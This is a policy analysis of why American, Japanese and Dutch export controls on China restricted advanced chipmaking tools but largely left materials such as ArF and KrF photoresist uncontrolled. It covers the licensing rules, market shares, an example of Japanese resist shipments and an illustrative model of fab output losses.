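# Why export controls on China targeted chipmaking tools but largely spared materials

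## Chipmaking tools, chipmaking materials and how export controls work

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain goods abroad. In October 2022 the United States used them to restrict China's ability to make advanced computer chips, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls. A chip factory, or fab, needs both tools and materials. Tools are the machines that build circuits on silicon, and materials are the chemicals, gases and wafers that those machines use up or turn into chips. But the three governments aimed their controls mainly at tools, and Chinese fabs could still buy most photoresists, gases, wet chemicals and wafers from abroad.

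### One pass through the fab

A fab builds chips in layers on a wafer, a thin disk of silicon. An advanced chip takes hundreds of process steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Many of those steps belong to a single cycle that the fab repeats layer after layer.

The cycle starts with deposition, in which a tool covers the wafer with a very thin film. The fab supplies the material for the film, either as gases that react on the wafer's surface or as a block of metal from which the tool knocks atoms loose. A coating machine then spreads photoresist over the film. The *Integrated Report 2024* (2025) from Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, a Japanese photoresist maker, explains that photoresist is a liquid made mainly of polymer, solvent and a light-sensitive compound, and that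 the rest of the cycle depends on it. In the exposure step, a lithography machine shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the circuit design, and the light changes the resist wherever it lands. Most lithography machines get their light from lasers that consume gases such as neon, krypton, argon and fluorine.

Next, a developer solution dissolves part of the resist, usually the exposed part, and leaves a stencil. An etching tool removes the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare, typically with a plasma of reactive gases. Stripping and cleaning tools then take off the leftover resist with more gas, or with acids and very pure water, and the wafer is ready for its next film. From time to time, a polishing tool grinds the surface flat with a slurry of fine particles. This happens dozens of times per wafer, according to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at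 Georgetown University.

The number of passes grows as circuits shrink. The industry names each generation of manufacturing, or node, by a length in nanometres (nm), and smaller means more advanced. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, counts more than 80 lithography steps for a modern 7 nm logic chip. Each step needs a fresh coat of resist.

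### What a fab buys once and what it reorders

Tools account for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, according to IAPS, and single machines range from $5–10 million to nearly $400 million for the most advanced lithography. A fab buys such a machine once and runs it for many years, but needs help to keep it running. The immersion lithography machines that Chinese fabs rely on, for example, need specialised maintenance about every six months, which their Dutch maker, ASML, often provides on site, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

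Because chipmaking tools last, a ban on selling them limits what a country can add but leaves in place what it already has. Buyers who expect a ban can also stock up before it takes effect. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, cite a *Financial Times* analysis of customs data from June and July 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands had announced controls but had barely begun to enforce them. China imported $5 billion of tools in those two months, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

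Unlike tools, materials must be reordered for as long as a fab operates. If a supplier stopped shipping, this would eventually affect every production line that depends on its product, including lines full of machines bought years earlier. Every patterned layer requires photoresist, yet photoresist sales are small compared with tool sales. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *統合レポート 2026* (2026), the company's latest integrated report, puts worldwide sales of semiconductor photoresist at $3.08 billion in 2025. Tool sales in the same year came to $135.1 billion, of which China bought $49.3 billion, according to Evertiq's *Semiconductor equipment billings reached $135B in 2025* (2026), which draws on data from the trade association SEMI. Photoresist is only one of many materials, so its sales understate what fabs spend on materials overall.

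A fab also cannot simply buy photoresist from any supplier that has stock. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo says it reformulates its resists for each customer's process and adjusts them repeatedly until they meet competing requirements. A fab that loses its supplier therefore has to repeat much of that work with another one. Materials differ a good deal in this respect, and some gases and acids are probably easier to replace.

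### The grades of photoresist

Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer lines, and chemists design each resist for one light source. Most resist grades are therefore named after their light source: KrF for krypton fluoride lasers, ArF for argon fluoride lasers, and EUV for extreme ultraviolet. An older grade, i-line, is named after a line in the spectrum of mercury lamps. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo matches the grades to nodes as follows.

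| Grade | Wavelength | Main range of nodes | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-line | 365 nm | 350 to 250 nm | Power chips, sensors, LEDs |
| KrF | 248 nm | 250 to 130 nm | Smartphones, servers, game consoles |
| ArF | 193 nm | 130 to 10 nm | AI chips, smartphones, wearable devices |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | Below 10 nm | AI chips, newest smartphones and servers |

The ArF row combines two products. In a dry ArF machine, the light reaches the wafer through air. An immersion machine holds a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image without changing the wavelength. The resist has to work in contact with that water. Immersion extended ArF lithography from around 65 nm to far smaller nodes.

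The lower limit of 10 nm for ArF is also less firm than it appears in the table. An immersion machine can print much finer features than one exposure would allow if the fab uses multi-patterning, which means exposing the same layer two, three or four times with slightly different patterns. The American Enterprise Institute notes that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without any EUV machines. Multi-patterning is slow and wasteful, and it should also raise demand for ArF immersion resist, since each extra exposure needs another coat.

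This matters when deciding which resist to control. EUV resist is the most advanced grade, but Chinese fabs have little use for it because the allies have kept EUV machines out of China. China's best chips depend on ArF immersion resist and, for less demanding layers, on older grades. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo sells EUV, ArF, KrF and i-line resists for the parts of an AI processor, and a thick form of KrF resist for 3D NAND, a type of memory with storage cells stacked in many layers. A leading-edge fab and a fab making chips for game consoles may thus buy the same grade, though seldom the identical formula.

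### Who supplies what

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands lead the market for chipmaking tools. According to CSET's figures for 2024, the Netherlands has 79% of the lithography market, nearly all of it ASML's, and Japan has 17%. American companies hold 61% of deposition, ahead of Japan (15%), the Netherlands (11%) and China (7%). In dry etching, the plasma method on which advanced nodes mostly rely, the United States has 59%, Japan 29% and China 11%. The American share of polishing tools is 60%. Concentration is even higher among the most advanced tools, where ASML makes every EUV machine and accounts for 90% of shipments of immersion machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML as the largest toolmaker overall, with 2025 sales of $27.5 billion, ahead of Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo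 Electron and KLA.

The *2016 Top Markets Report Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2016), from the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, already credited the same three countries with over 90% of the market. China has since gained ground in simpler tools. CSET found that Chinese toolmakers raised their share of the deposition market from 2% to 7% between 2019 and 2024 and gained about nine percentage points in dry etching. They made almost no headway in lithography, where they have just 4% of the market even for old i-line machines, or in atomic layer deposition, the most precise way of laying down a film.

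Japanese companies dominate the photoresist market. According to Mizuho Bank, Kodak developed the first resists in the United States in the 1950s, and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo began work on its own resists in 1962, followed by JSR, Sumitomo Chemical, Fujifilm and Shin-Etsu Chemical. Japan now has over 70% of the world market and 95% of the market for EUV resist, according to the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*, cited by the research firm TrendForce. Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*, using data from QYResearch, puts three Japanese companies' combined share of EUV resist at about 90%. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo reports that by volume it ranks first in EUV (29.3%), KrF (33.3%) and the i-line class (25.3%), and fourth in ArF (14.4%).

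These shares are rougher than those for tools. The *Commercial Times* claims that Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu together control about 80% of the world market, which is hard to reconcile with the 26.1% that Tokyo Ohka Kogyo reports for itself. A market-research listing at MarketPublishers puts the top six producers' combined share at 84.6% in 2024 and includes an American and a South Korean company among the leading makers. Still, the estimates all suggest a small group of suppliers, most of them Japanese. The *Commercial Times* also reports that Chinese makers could meet about 5% of domestic demand for KrF resist and that China relied almost entirely on Japan for ArF resist.

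Tools and materials therefore both meet the usual test for a chokepoint, which is that China needs the input for advanced chips and only the United States and its allies can supply it. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, applied that test nearly two years before the American controls and recommended restricting photomasks and photoresists together with advanced tools, but governments took up the part about tools.

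### What the law allows

A government can attach a licence requirement to an item, a buyer or a purpose. A list-based control covers a specified item, whoever in the restricted country buys it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the main list. An end-user control depends on who the buyer is. The American version is the Entity List, which includes the Chinese companies Huawei and YMTC, a memory maker. An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item, and it can apply to items that are on no list.

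The last type matters most for materials. Allen and Goldston recount that American end-use controls concerned weapons of mass destruction until October 2022, when the bureau extended them to the production of advanced chips in China. An American gas or resist that is not on any list can therefore still require a licence if it is going to an advanced fab there. At the same time, the bureau began requiring licences from Americans who assist such a fab in person, which is a serious matter for machines that need regular servicing.

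Exports that need a licence can still be approved. Much depends on whether officials apply a presumption of denial, which means refusing applications unless there is a strong reason to approve them. An earlier CSET survey of the controls on China found that American lists covered certain photomasks, resists, gases and wafers well before 2022. Officials, however, decided those applications case by case and approved most of them.

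Two further rules extend American law to goods made elsewhere. The de minimis rule applies to foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content. The foreign direct product rule applies to certain foreign-made goods that American technology or software helped to produce, either directly or through the factory's equipment. Both rules apply more readily to machines than to chemicals. ASML's lithography machines contain light sources from Cymer, a California company. Since December 2024, the United States has also claimed jurisdiction over some foreign tools if they contain any American-origin chip. Japanese photoresist contains no chips and perhaps no American ingredients. The United States might still claim jurisdiction through the equipment in the plant that made it, but that basis looks weaker, so Japan's cooperation would matter more.

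Japan and the Netherlands have narrower powers. Allen and Goldston surveyed them as they stood in March 2025.

| Power | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| List-based | Yes | Yes, under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act: Article 48 for goods, Article 25 for technology | Yes, the EU list plus national additions under Article 9 of EU Regulation 2021/821 |
| End-user | Yes, the Entity List | Only for links to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses | None |
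| End-use | Yes, including advanced chipmaking | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction, military uses, cyber-surveillance |
| Foreign-made goods | Foreign direct product and de minimis rules | No real equivalent | No real equivalent |

Japan and the Netherlands built their export control systems around international agreements, chiefly the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose more than forty member states agree on common control lists by consensus. Russia is a member and can block new entries, so sensitive technology has little chance of being added. The two countries therefore used national powers to control chipmaking tools. Article 48 of Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the government restrict exports that would obstruct international peace and security, and Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state control unlisted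 items for reasons of public security or human rights.

Neither provision is limited to machines. In July 2019, Japan required individual licences to export hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals to South Korea. A lack of legal authority therefore cannot explain why Japanese companies could keep selling photoresist to China.

The gaps in the table do make a control on chemicals harder to target. Japan has no end-use control for advanced chipmaking, so it cannot leave a resist off its list and still require a licence when the buyer is an advanced fab. It would have to list the whole grade of resist and judge each application, including many from fabs that make ordinary chips. Tools raise the same problem, since an immersion machine sold for an older node can also make 7 nm chips. But a fab orders a machine once and resist repeatedly, so a control on resist would produce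 more applications to judge.

### Four possible explanations

Controls on tools may be more effective, because tools are harder to replace and a country without them cannot build new advanced capacity. Chemical suppliers and their governments, especially Japan's, may have resisted controls that threatened sales and invited retaliation. Officials may have concluded that they could not police chemicals, which are shipped frequently and used to make both older and newer chips. Or they may have feared that a cutoff would lead China to replace foreign materials with its own sooner, ending the dependence that gave them leverage.

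## What the American, Japanese and Dutch rules cover

All three governments control some materials, mainly those used only in EUV lithography and a few that were on international control lists before 2022. The American end-use rule for advanced Chinese fabs also covers photoresists, gases and acids that exporters can otherwise ship freely, but it seldom applies to Japanese photoresist.

### Three rounds of American tool controls

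The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first round of US controls on 7 October 2022, creating a list entry, 3B090, for 11 types of tool. These tools were useful only for advanced chips and had no foreign substitute, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Exporters needed a licence to send them to any fab in China. For most other tools, they needed one only if the fab made advanced chips. BIS set the thresholds at 16 nm or below for logic chips, 18 nm or below for DRAM (working memory) and 128 or more layers for NAND (storage memory).

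In an example from CSIS, SMIC's 14 nm fabs faced a presumption of denial for all American tools, but its 28 nm fabs could buy general-purpose ones under the new rule.

In October 2023, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the tool controls in response to public comments. BIS dropped entry 3B090 and listed its tools under two older entries, 3B001 and 3B002. In December 2024, BIS added more tools, extended American jurisdiction to certain foreign-made goods and restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need (BIS, 2024). According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the 2024 changes also covered tools that can make both older and advanced chips, and BIS added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List.

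The rules now describe tools in great detail. In the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, entry 3B001 has 18 items for deposition tools alone, many of them specific to one metal such as cobalt, tungsten or ruthenium. It also covers one kind of dry etching tool if the tool has a pulsed power source, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements. Another entry, 3B993, covers similar tools with slower valves and as few as 10 elements.

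None of the three rounds added photoresists, etching gases, wet chemicals or polishing slurries to the list. In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service still counted "materials and intermediates" among the parts of the supply chain open to China.

### Materials on the American list

Many of the materials on the list were added before the chip controls. Besides masks and resists, *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) names hydrogen fluoride, some compound-semiconductor wafers and dopants, which fabs add to silicon to change its conductivity.

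The current list classes the items closest to the lithography machine as equipment, under entry 3B001. They include EUV mask blanks (item j), which are masks before patterning; EUV pellicles (item l), the thin membranes that keep dust off a mask; and finished EUV masks (item q). A fab reuses a mask many times, so one could also class these items as tools. Like EUV resist, they are of little use to Chinese fabs.

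Chemicals and wafers have their own group, 3C. Entries 3C003 and 3C004 cover compounds such as arsine and phosphine if they are more than 99.999% pure. Several others cover wafers of silicon carbide, gallium nitride and similar materials, which are used mainly in power and radio chips. Entries 3C907 to 3C909 cover silicon and germanium with nearly all of certain isotopes removed, which are specialised materials for quantum computing. Hydrogen fluoride is in another part of the list because it is also used to make chemical weapons. The group has no entry for ordinary silicon wafers, polishing slurries, developers or most of the gases a fab uses.

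Photoresist has two main entries, which divide at 193 nm, the wavelength of ArF lithography. Exports to China under entry 3C002 require a licence. This entry covers positive resists, whose exposed part dissolves, if they are optimised for wavelengths below 193 nm and down to 15 nm. It also covers all resists for wavelengths between 15 and 1 nm, which includes EUV at 13.5 nm. Entry 3C992 covers positive resists for wavelengths between 370 and 193 nm. That range includes i-line, KrF and, at its lower end, ArF resist, the grades that Chinese fabs use. BIS controls 3C992 only for anti-terrorism reasons, which apply to a few countries such as North Korea but not to China.

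BIS (2018) set the current limit when it revised both entries to carry out decisions that the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had made in 2017. The earlier limit appears to have been 245 nm. If so, ArF resist needed a licence until 2018, four years before the United States began its campaign against advanced chipmaking in China.

The entries for lithography machines draw a finer distinction. They also start from the wavelength, but a machine with a 193 nm light source can still be on the list if it prints small enough features. BIS calculates the smallest feature as follows:

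feature size = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

K is a fixed factor of 0.25, and the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. A typical immersion machine has an aperture of 1.35, which gives 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm. A dry ArF machine with an aperture of 0.93 gives about 52 nm. The limit is 45 nm, so the formula covers the immersion machine but not the dry one. Entries 3B001 and 3B993 add a second test, for how precisely the machine aligns one pattern with another.

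The list classifies resists by wavelength, with no equivalent of this formula. Dry and immersion ArF machines use the same wavelength, so the list treats the immersion resist that SMIC needs for 7 nm chips the same as the dry resist for much older chips.

### The end-use rule for advanced fabs

The end-use rule of October 2022 covers much more than the list. The rule, section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), requires a licence for "any items subject to the EAR" if the exporter knows that they will help make chips at a Chinese facility with advanced production (BIS, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, 2025). Nearly everything made in or shipped from the United States is subject to the EAR. An American company can sell sulphuric acid to most Chinese buyers without a licence, but it needs one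 to supply a 7 nm fab. The usual licence exceptions do not apply.

When an exporter cannot tell what a fab makes, the licence requirement narrows to the equipment, materials, software and technology in Category 3, the electronics part of the list. ArF photoresist is in Category 3 as entry 3C992, so an American supplier needs a licence to ship it unless the supplier has established that the fab makes only older chips. Sulphuric acid has no entry in Category 3, so the supplier can ship it to such a fab without a licence.

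Another paragraph of the same section requires American exporters to get a licence before sending Chinese toolmakers anything on the list for use in developing or producing chipmaking equipment. A company that builds lithography machines has to test them with photoresist, so the rule probably also covers American ArF resist sent for that purpose.

Applications from Chinese-owned fabs normally face a presumption of denial. Those from fabs whose owners are based in the United States or certain allied countries get a presumption of approval, which helps the South Korean and Taiwanese companies that make chips in China. BIS applies a softer standard, case-by-case review, if a foreign-made product does the same job and is not subject to the requirement. Many American chemicals have a Japanese competitor, so their suppliers can ask for this treatment. It is less clear whether BIS would agree for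 photoresist, because resist makers tailor their products to each fab and officials might conclude that no other resist does the same job.

Entity List designations can be just as broad. Khan notes that the listings of Huawei and the memory maker Fujian Jinhua covered everything under BIS's jurisdiction, including materials. SMIC is also listed, so its American suppliers need a licence even for its 28 nm fabs, regardless of what section 744.23 would allow. But a listing applies only to the companies and subsidiaries that BIS names. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2025 that Changxin Memory Technologies, a leading Chinese memory maker, was still not listed. The end-use rule fills part of that gap because it applies to advanced fabs no matter who owns them.

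### What the rule cost one American supplier

The effect on materials soon showed in the sales of Entegris, a Massachusetts company that supplies fabs with speciality chemicals, gases, filters and containers. When it published its third-quarter results for 2022, Entegris estimated that the new controls would reduce its sales in the following quarter by $40–50 million. According to the *ENTG Q4 2022 Earnings Call*, the actual figure was close to $40 million, against total sales of $946 million. The company expected to lose about $20 million in sales in each quarter of 2023.

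The estimates cover all of Entegris' products, so chemicals account for only part of the loss, though probably a large part. Chief executive Bertrand Loy told analysts that the speciality chemicals division had more exposure to advanced Chinese fabs than any other division. The division's sales fell by 9% from the previous quarter to $204 million, although a slump in the chip market also contributed.

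Entegris lost roughly 4% of its sales even though most of its products were on no list that restricted exports to China. The loss was noticeable but hardly threatened the company. The United States restricted materials for the fabs that mattered most to its policy but left them unrestricted for all the others, and it had little control over chemicals from other countries.

### Japan's 23 items and later additions

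Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued its first round of chip controls in May 2023, after talks with the United States. The controls took effect on 23 July. Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Government Imposes Additional Controls on Semiconductor Related Items* lists 23 items: 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three for cleaning, three for etching, one for annealing (heat treatment) and one for inspection.

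Only one of the items Japan added, the EUV pellicle, resembles a material. Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained*, places it in the lithography group, together with machines for making pellicles, machines that coat wafers with EUV resist, and ArF immersion machines. Japan did not need a new item for EUV resist because the common Wassenaar list already covered it. Khan reports that Japan, like the other Wassenaar members that lead in chipmaking, has aligned its rules with that list. The American resist entries also follow it.

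Japan did need a new entry to control immersion machines. Its older entry for lithography machines uses a factor of 0.35 to calculate feature size, according to CISTEC's *リソグラフィ装置（貨物等省令第６条第十七号ヘ、ヲ、エ、テ）* (2026), a handbook chapter from a Tokyo centre that advises exporters. This gives an immersion machine a feature size of 50 nm, which is above the 45 nm limit, so the older entry does not control it, although the American test would.

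The Japanese rules do not mention China. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* stresses that they apply to all destinations. Hamamoto writes that exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories but need an individual licence for each sale to the roughly 160 others, including China. If Japan added ArF resist to these controls, its companies would need some form of licence to supply their customers in Taiwan and South Korea as well.

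METI has amended its rules several times since:

| In force | Main additions | Chipmaking materials |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Certain low-temperature chips, electron microscopes for imaging chips, quantum computers; new thresholds for some of the 23 items | None |
| May 2025 | Nanoimprint lithography, mask writing tools, further chip and quantum items | Some, probably for quantum devices |
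| October 2025 | Wider checks on unlisted goods that could serve conventional weapons | None by name |
| February 2026 | Peptide synthesisers, special metal powders, modules with reprogrammable logic chips | None |

The first and last rows follow two METI presentations, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024) and *外為法関連の制度改正について* (2025). The May 2025 round is the least clear about materials. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, which introduces a translation of the draft, mentions tighter restrictions on materials but does not specify them. Isotopically pure silicon and germanium are the most likely candidates, since the same round covered quantum computing and US controls on these materials apply worldwide.

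In October 2025, Japan added an end-use control on certain unlisted goods. METI's *補完的輸出規制の見直しについて* (2025) explains that exporters must now apply for a licence if they judge that these goods are likely to help develop or make conventional weapons. METI's examples are machine tools, integrated circuits and drone parts. The control does not cover photoresist for advanced chips, because photoresist is not in any of the six categories that Hamamoto lists and making advanced chips does not by itself count as making weapons.

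METI also publishes an End User List, which it expanded at the same time to 835 organisations. An exporter dealing with one of them needs a licence unless the goods clearly will not be used for weapons, according to METI's *大量破壊兵器等の懸念又は通常兵器の開発等、取引状況等の確認を要する外国・地域所在団体の情報を提供する「外国ユーザーリスト」を改正しました* (2025). The ministry emphasises that this is not a list of banned customers. This makes it much weaker than the American Entity List, which requires a licence even when the goods have no link to weapons.

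As of 6 November 2026, Hamamoto had found no newer amendment that changed what the chip controls cover. METI widened a separate reporting duty in August 2026 to require companies to notify it before transferring technology for gallium nitride wafers abroad. That duty applies to know-how, so exporters can still sell the wafers under the existing rules.

### The Dutch additions

The Dutch government stopped granting licences for EUV machines to China in 2019, according to CSIS. In March 2023, The Japan Times (2023) reported that the government would also restrict some immersion machines. The resulting national regulation, which took effect on 1 September 2023, covers the more precise immersion machines, certain deposition tools, EUV pellicles and the equipment for making pellicles. The government extended it to older immersion models in September 2024 and to some measuring and inspection tools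 in April 2025.

Of the chip items the Netherlands added to its controls in 2023, only the pellicle comes close to being a material, as in Japan. EUV resist and EUV mask blanks were already on the common EU list, which follows the Wassenaar text. The Netherlands has not used its national powers to add ArF resist, KrF resist or the chemicals that go with them.

### Two shipments of Japanese photoresist

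Suppose a company that makes ArF immersion resist in Japan receives two orders from China, one from a 28 nm fab whose owner is not on any government's list, and one from SMIC, which would use the resist to make 7 nm chips.

For the 28 nm order, the company first checks the Japanese list. The company's resist works at 193 nm, and the resist entry covers wavelengths below that, so the product is not on the list. The company then checks for any link to weapons and finds none, so it needs no Japanese licence.

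The company can ship the resist because American controls probably don't apply to it and Dutch controls don't cover goods sent directly from Japan to China. American controls apply only if the resist is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Although it is made outside the United States, it could fall under the EAR's de minimis rule if controlled American ingredients made up more than 25% of its value, the usual threshold for China. That is unlikely for a resist from Japanese suppliers. The foreign direct product rules of December 2024 extend to foreign-made tools and chips, according to the Congressional Research Service, but they don't cover resist.

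The 7 nm order gives almost the same result. METI's list does not depend on what the fab produces. If the buyer is on the End User List, the company has to satisfy itself that the resist clearly will not be used for weapons, or apply for a licence. In American law, section 744.23 and SMIC's Entity List status would both require a licence, but only for goods subject to the EAR, and the resist is still not subject to it.

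Two American rules could complicate a sale, though neither seems likely to stop an ordinary one. If the chips are for Huawei, a broader foreign direct product rule from 2020 may apply, and the company would have to check whether the equipment in its own plant derives from American technology. Any Americans on its staff may also need a licence to support an advanced Chinese fab, although BIS later exempted most employees of companies based in allied countries.

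The outcome changes if the same resist comes from a plant in the United States. The supplier can send it to the 28 nm fab without a licence, provided it knows that the fab makes no advanced chips. It needs a licence to supply SMIC's 7 nm line because SMIC is on the Entity List, and the end-use rule would require one even if SMIC were not listed.

The rules are stricter for the machine that exposes the resist. ASML needs a Dutch licence to sell a listed immersion machine to the 28 nm fab, whatever the fab plans to make with it. The fab's regular deliveries of Japanese resist don't require government permission.

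The table shows whether a company needs a licence to export each of the main inputs from the United States, Japan or the Netherlands to an ordinary Chinese fab that makes only older chips. For an advanced Chinese fab, every entry in the American column would be "yes".

| Input | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced immersion lithography machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced deposition tools | Yes, many types | Yes, many types | Yes, a few types |
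| EUV mask blanks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EUV pellicles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EUV resist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ArF, KrF and i-line resist | No | No | No |
| Very pure arsine and phosphine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary silicon wafers | No | No | No |
| Polishing slurries and most other chemicals | No | No | No |

### Stated aims and licensing practice

The official reasons for controlling tools do not explain why ArF resist stayed off the lists. BIS (2023) describes the 2022 controls as a measured approach that concentrated on key technologies and interfered with trade "no more than necessary". METI cites the need to prevent military use, and said it revised its tool thresholds in 2024 to create a level playing field with other countries' controls. These statements could reflect a preference for controlling tools or a concern for chemical exporters, but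 they are too general to show which.

In its comment on the Japanese draft, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令案等」に対する意見* (2023), CISTEC welcomed METI's decision to publish a list of items instead of adopting an American-style end-use rule, which it considered less clear and more burdensome for exporters. It also approved of METI's apparent decision to limit the list, more or less, to chokepoints and leave out other goods that could help make advanced chips. CISTEC was interpreting the ministry's intentions from outside, but its comment does show that METI had a broader American model to draw on and that people who advise exporters were glad it chose a narrower one.

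The published rules are also a poor guide to how governments decide licence applications. In the years when American officials approved most applications for China, listing an item often meant little more than paperwork. Governments can tighten their practice without changing a published rule. CSIS notes that the Dutch could switch from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without announcing it. BIS can notify a single company that it needs a licence for a particular customer.

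Entegris expected its quarterly loss to halve between late 2022 and 2023. Under the regulations, the expected drop could have come from BIS approving some sales, Entegris establishing that some of its customers were not making advanced chips, or Entegris finding other buyers.

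## Policy analyses: why planners put tools first

Khan's January 2021 brief for CSET recommended restricting materials as well as tools. Khan expected a photoresist cutoff to reduce capacity at existing Chinese fabs faster than a tool ban would. But cutting off the most important resist would also have stopped fabs that make ordinary chips, and the United States said in 2022 that it was targeting advanced chips.

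### Khan's options

Khan wanted China to keep importing its most advanced chips, so that the United States and its allies could deny them to the Chinese military while still selling them to ordinary companies. To preserve that dependence, they would have to slow China's construction of advanced fabs. Fabs had received 65% of China's early chip subsidies, while toolmakers and materials suppliers together had received only 8%. Khan therefore expected Chinese fabs to keep relying on foreign tools and materials.

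Khan favored controlling an item only if every country that made it joined the control and China could not make it. Otherwise, Chinese buyers could switch to another supplier. It therefore helped if only a few governments had to agree. It also helped if the item was clearly linked to a process node, because officials could then restrict advanced chips without restricting older ones.

| What to control | Governments needed | Link to a node | Main drawback, according to Khan |
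|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography tools only | Netherlands and Japan | Close | The Dutch might refuse |
| Other advanced tools only | United States and Japan, plus others for some tools | Looser | China is most likely to catch up here |
| All advanced tools | United States, Netherlands and Japan, plus others if needed | Mixed | More complex rules |
| Photomasks, photoresists and mask-making tools | United States, Japan and South Korea, plus Taiwan for masks and Germany and Sweden for mask-making tools | Close | None given |

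Controlling lithography alone was the simplest option, because a fab that cannot buy the right lithography machine has no use for the other machines at that node. If the Dutch refused to take part, the United States and Japan could still restrict etching, implantation and inspection tools. But many of those tools are used at several nodes, so officials would have to judge each license application by the fab that placed the order.

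Controlling all the advanced tools would take more work, but Khan saw two advantages. The United States would give up its own sales, which might persuade the Dutch and Japanese to give up theirs. China would also have to replace every kind of tool at once, and might keep importing chips instead.

Khan proposed controls on materials as well as tools. The materials proposal included the machines that make photomasks, because China would find it harder to produce its own masks without them. Khan wrote that the supplier countries "should" control masks, which is slightly firmer than saying they "can expand" controls on photoresists. But in the summary of the brief, Khan recommended a presumption of denial for both.

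Even this plan left out most materials. An appendix lists 300 mm silicon wafers as a chokepoint, but none of Khan's options include them. The list omits gases, wet chemicals and polishing slurries.

Khan also estimated what controls would cost the toolmakers. Chinese fabs were likely to spend $13.2 billion on tools in 2021, with 94% of it going to companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. At a gross margin of 45%, losing two years of sales to a complete ban would cost those companies about $11.2 billion. A ban limited to fabs at 16 nm and below would cost them about $920 million. Khan suggested that governments make up the loss with research funding.

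The brief has no such estimate for materials suppliers. Khan argued that these suppliers would lose little in the long run, because fabs in other countries would make the chips that China could not and would need the same materials. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but a Japanese resist maker could not be sure of winning the new orders.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal commission, gave narrower advice in the same year. Its final report, as quoted by CSIS, called for a presumption of denial for advanced tools, especially EUV and immersion lithography machines. The commission expected this policy to slow Chinese production of 7 nm and 5 nm chips. It also expected production at 16 nm and below to suffer, because fabs would find it harder to repair or replace their existing machines. The recommendation does not mention materials.

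### What each cutoff does to a fab over two years

Khan compared photoresists to printer ink cartridges because a fab has to keep buying them. A ban on tools might also shrink China's advanced capacity as machines broke down, but Khan considered this more speculative and thought it could take years.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how large the difference between the two cutoffs could be. Suppose a Chinese fab processes 40,000 wafers a month and plans to add machines for another 1,000 every month, so that it reaches 64,000 after two years. It then loses access to one of two things:

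- **New tools.** The fab can still buy materials and keep its machines running, but it has no spare machines and cannot expand.
- **Foreign photoresist.** The fab has enough in stock for four months. It stops expanding, since it has no use for more machines.

In a second version of each case, Chinese suppliers step in from month 13. Chinese toolmakers can equip half of the planned expansion, or a Chinese resist maker can supply enough resist for 30,000 wafers a month. Wafers that depend on these products have a yield (the share of chips that work) a third lower than normal, so each counts as two-thirds of a normal wafer in the table.

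| Thousands of wafers | Month 4 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 44 | 46 | 52 | 58 | 64 | 1,260 |
| No new tools | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 960 |
| Chinese tools from month 13 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 42 | 44 | 986 |
| No photoresist after stock runs out | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Chinese photoresist from month 13 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 400 |

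The fab loses 24% of its planned output over two years under the tool ban and 87% under the resist cutoff. By month 11, the fab without resist has lost more output than it would lose in two years under the tool ban. Chinese suppliers reduce the losses to 22% and 68%. Rationing would not help much. The fab could make its resist last eight months by running at half speed, but it would still process only 160,000 wafers.

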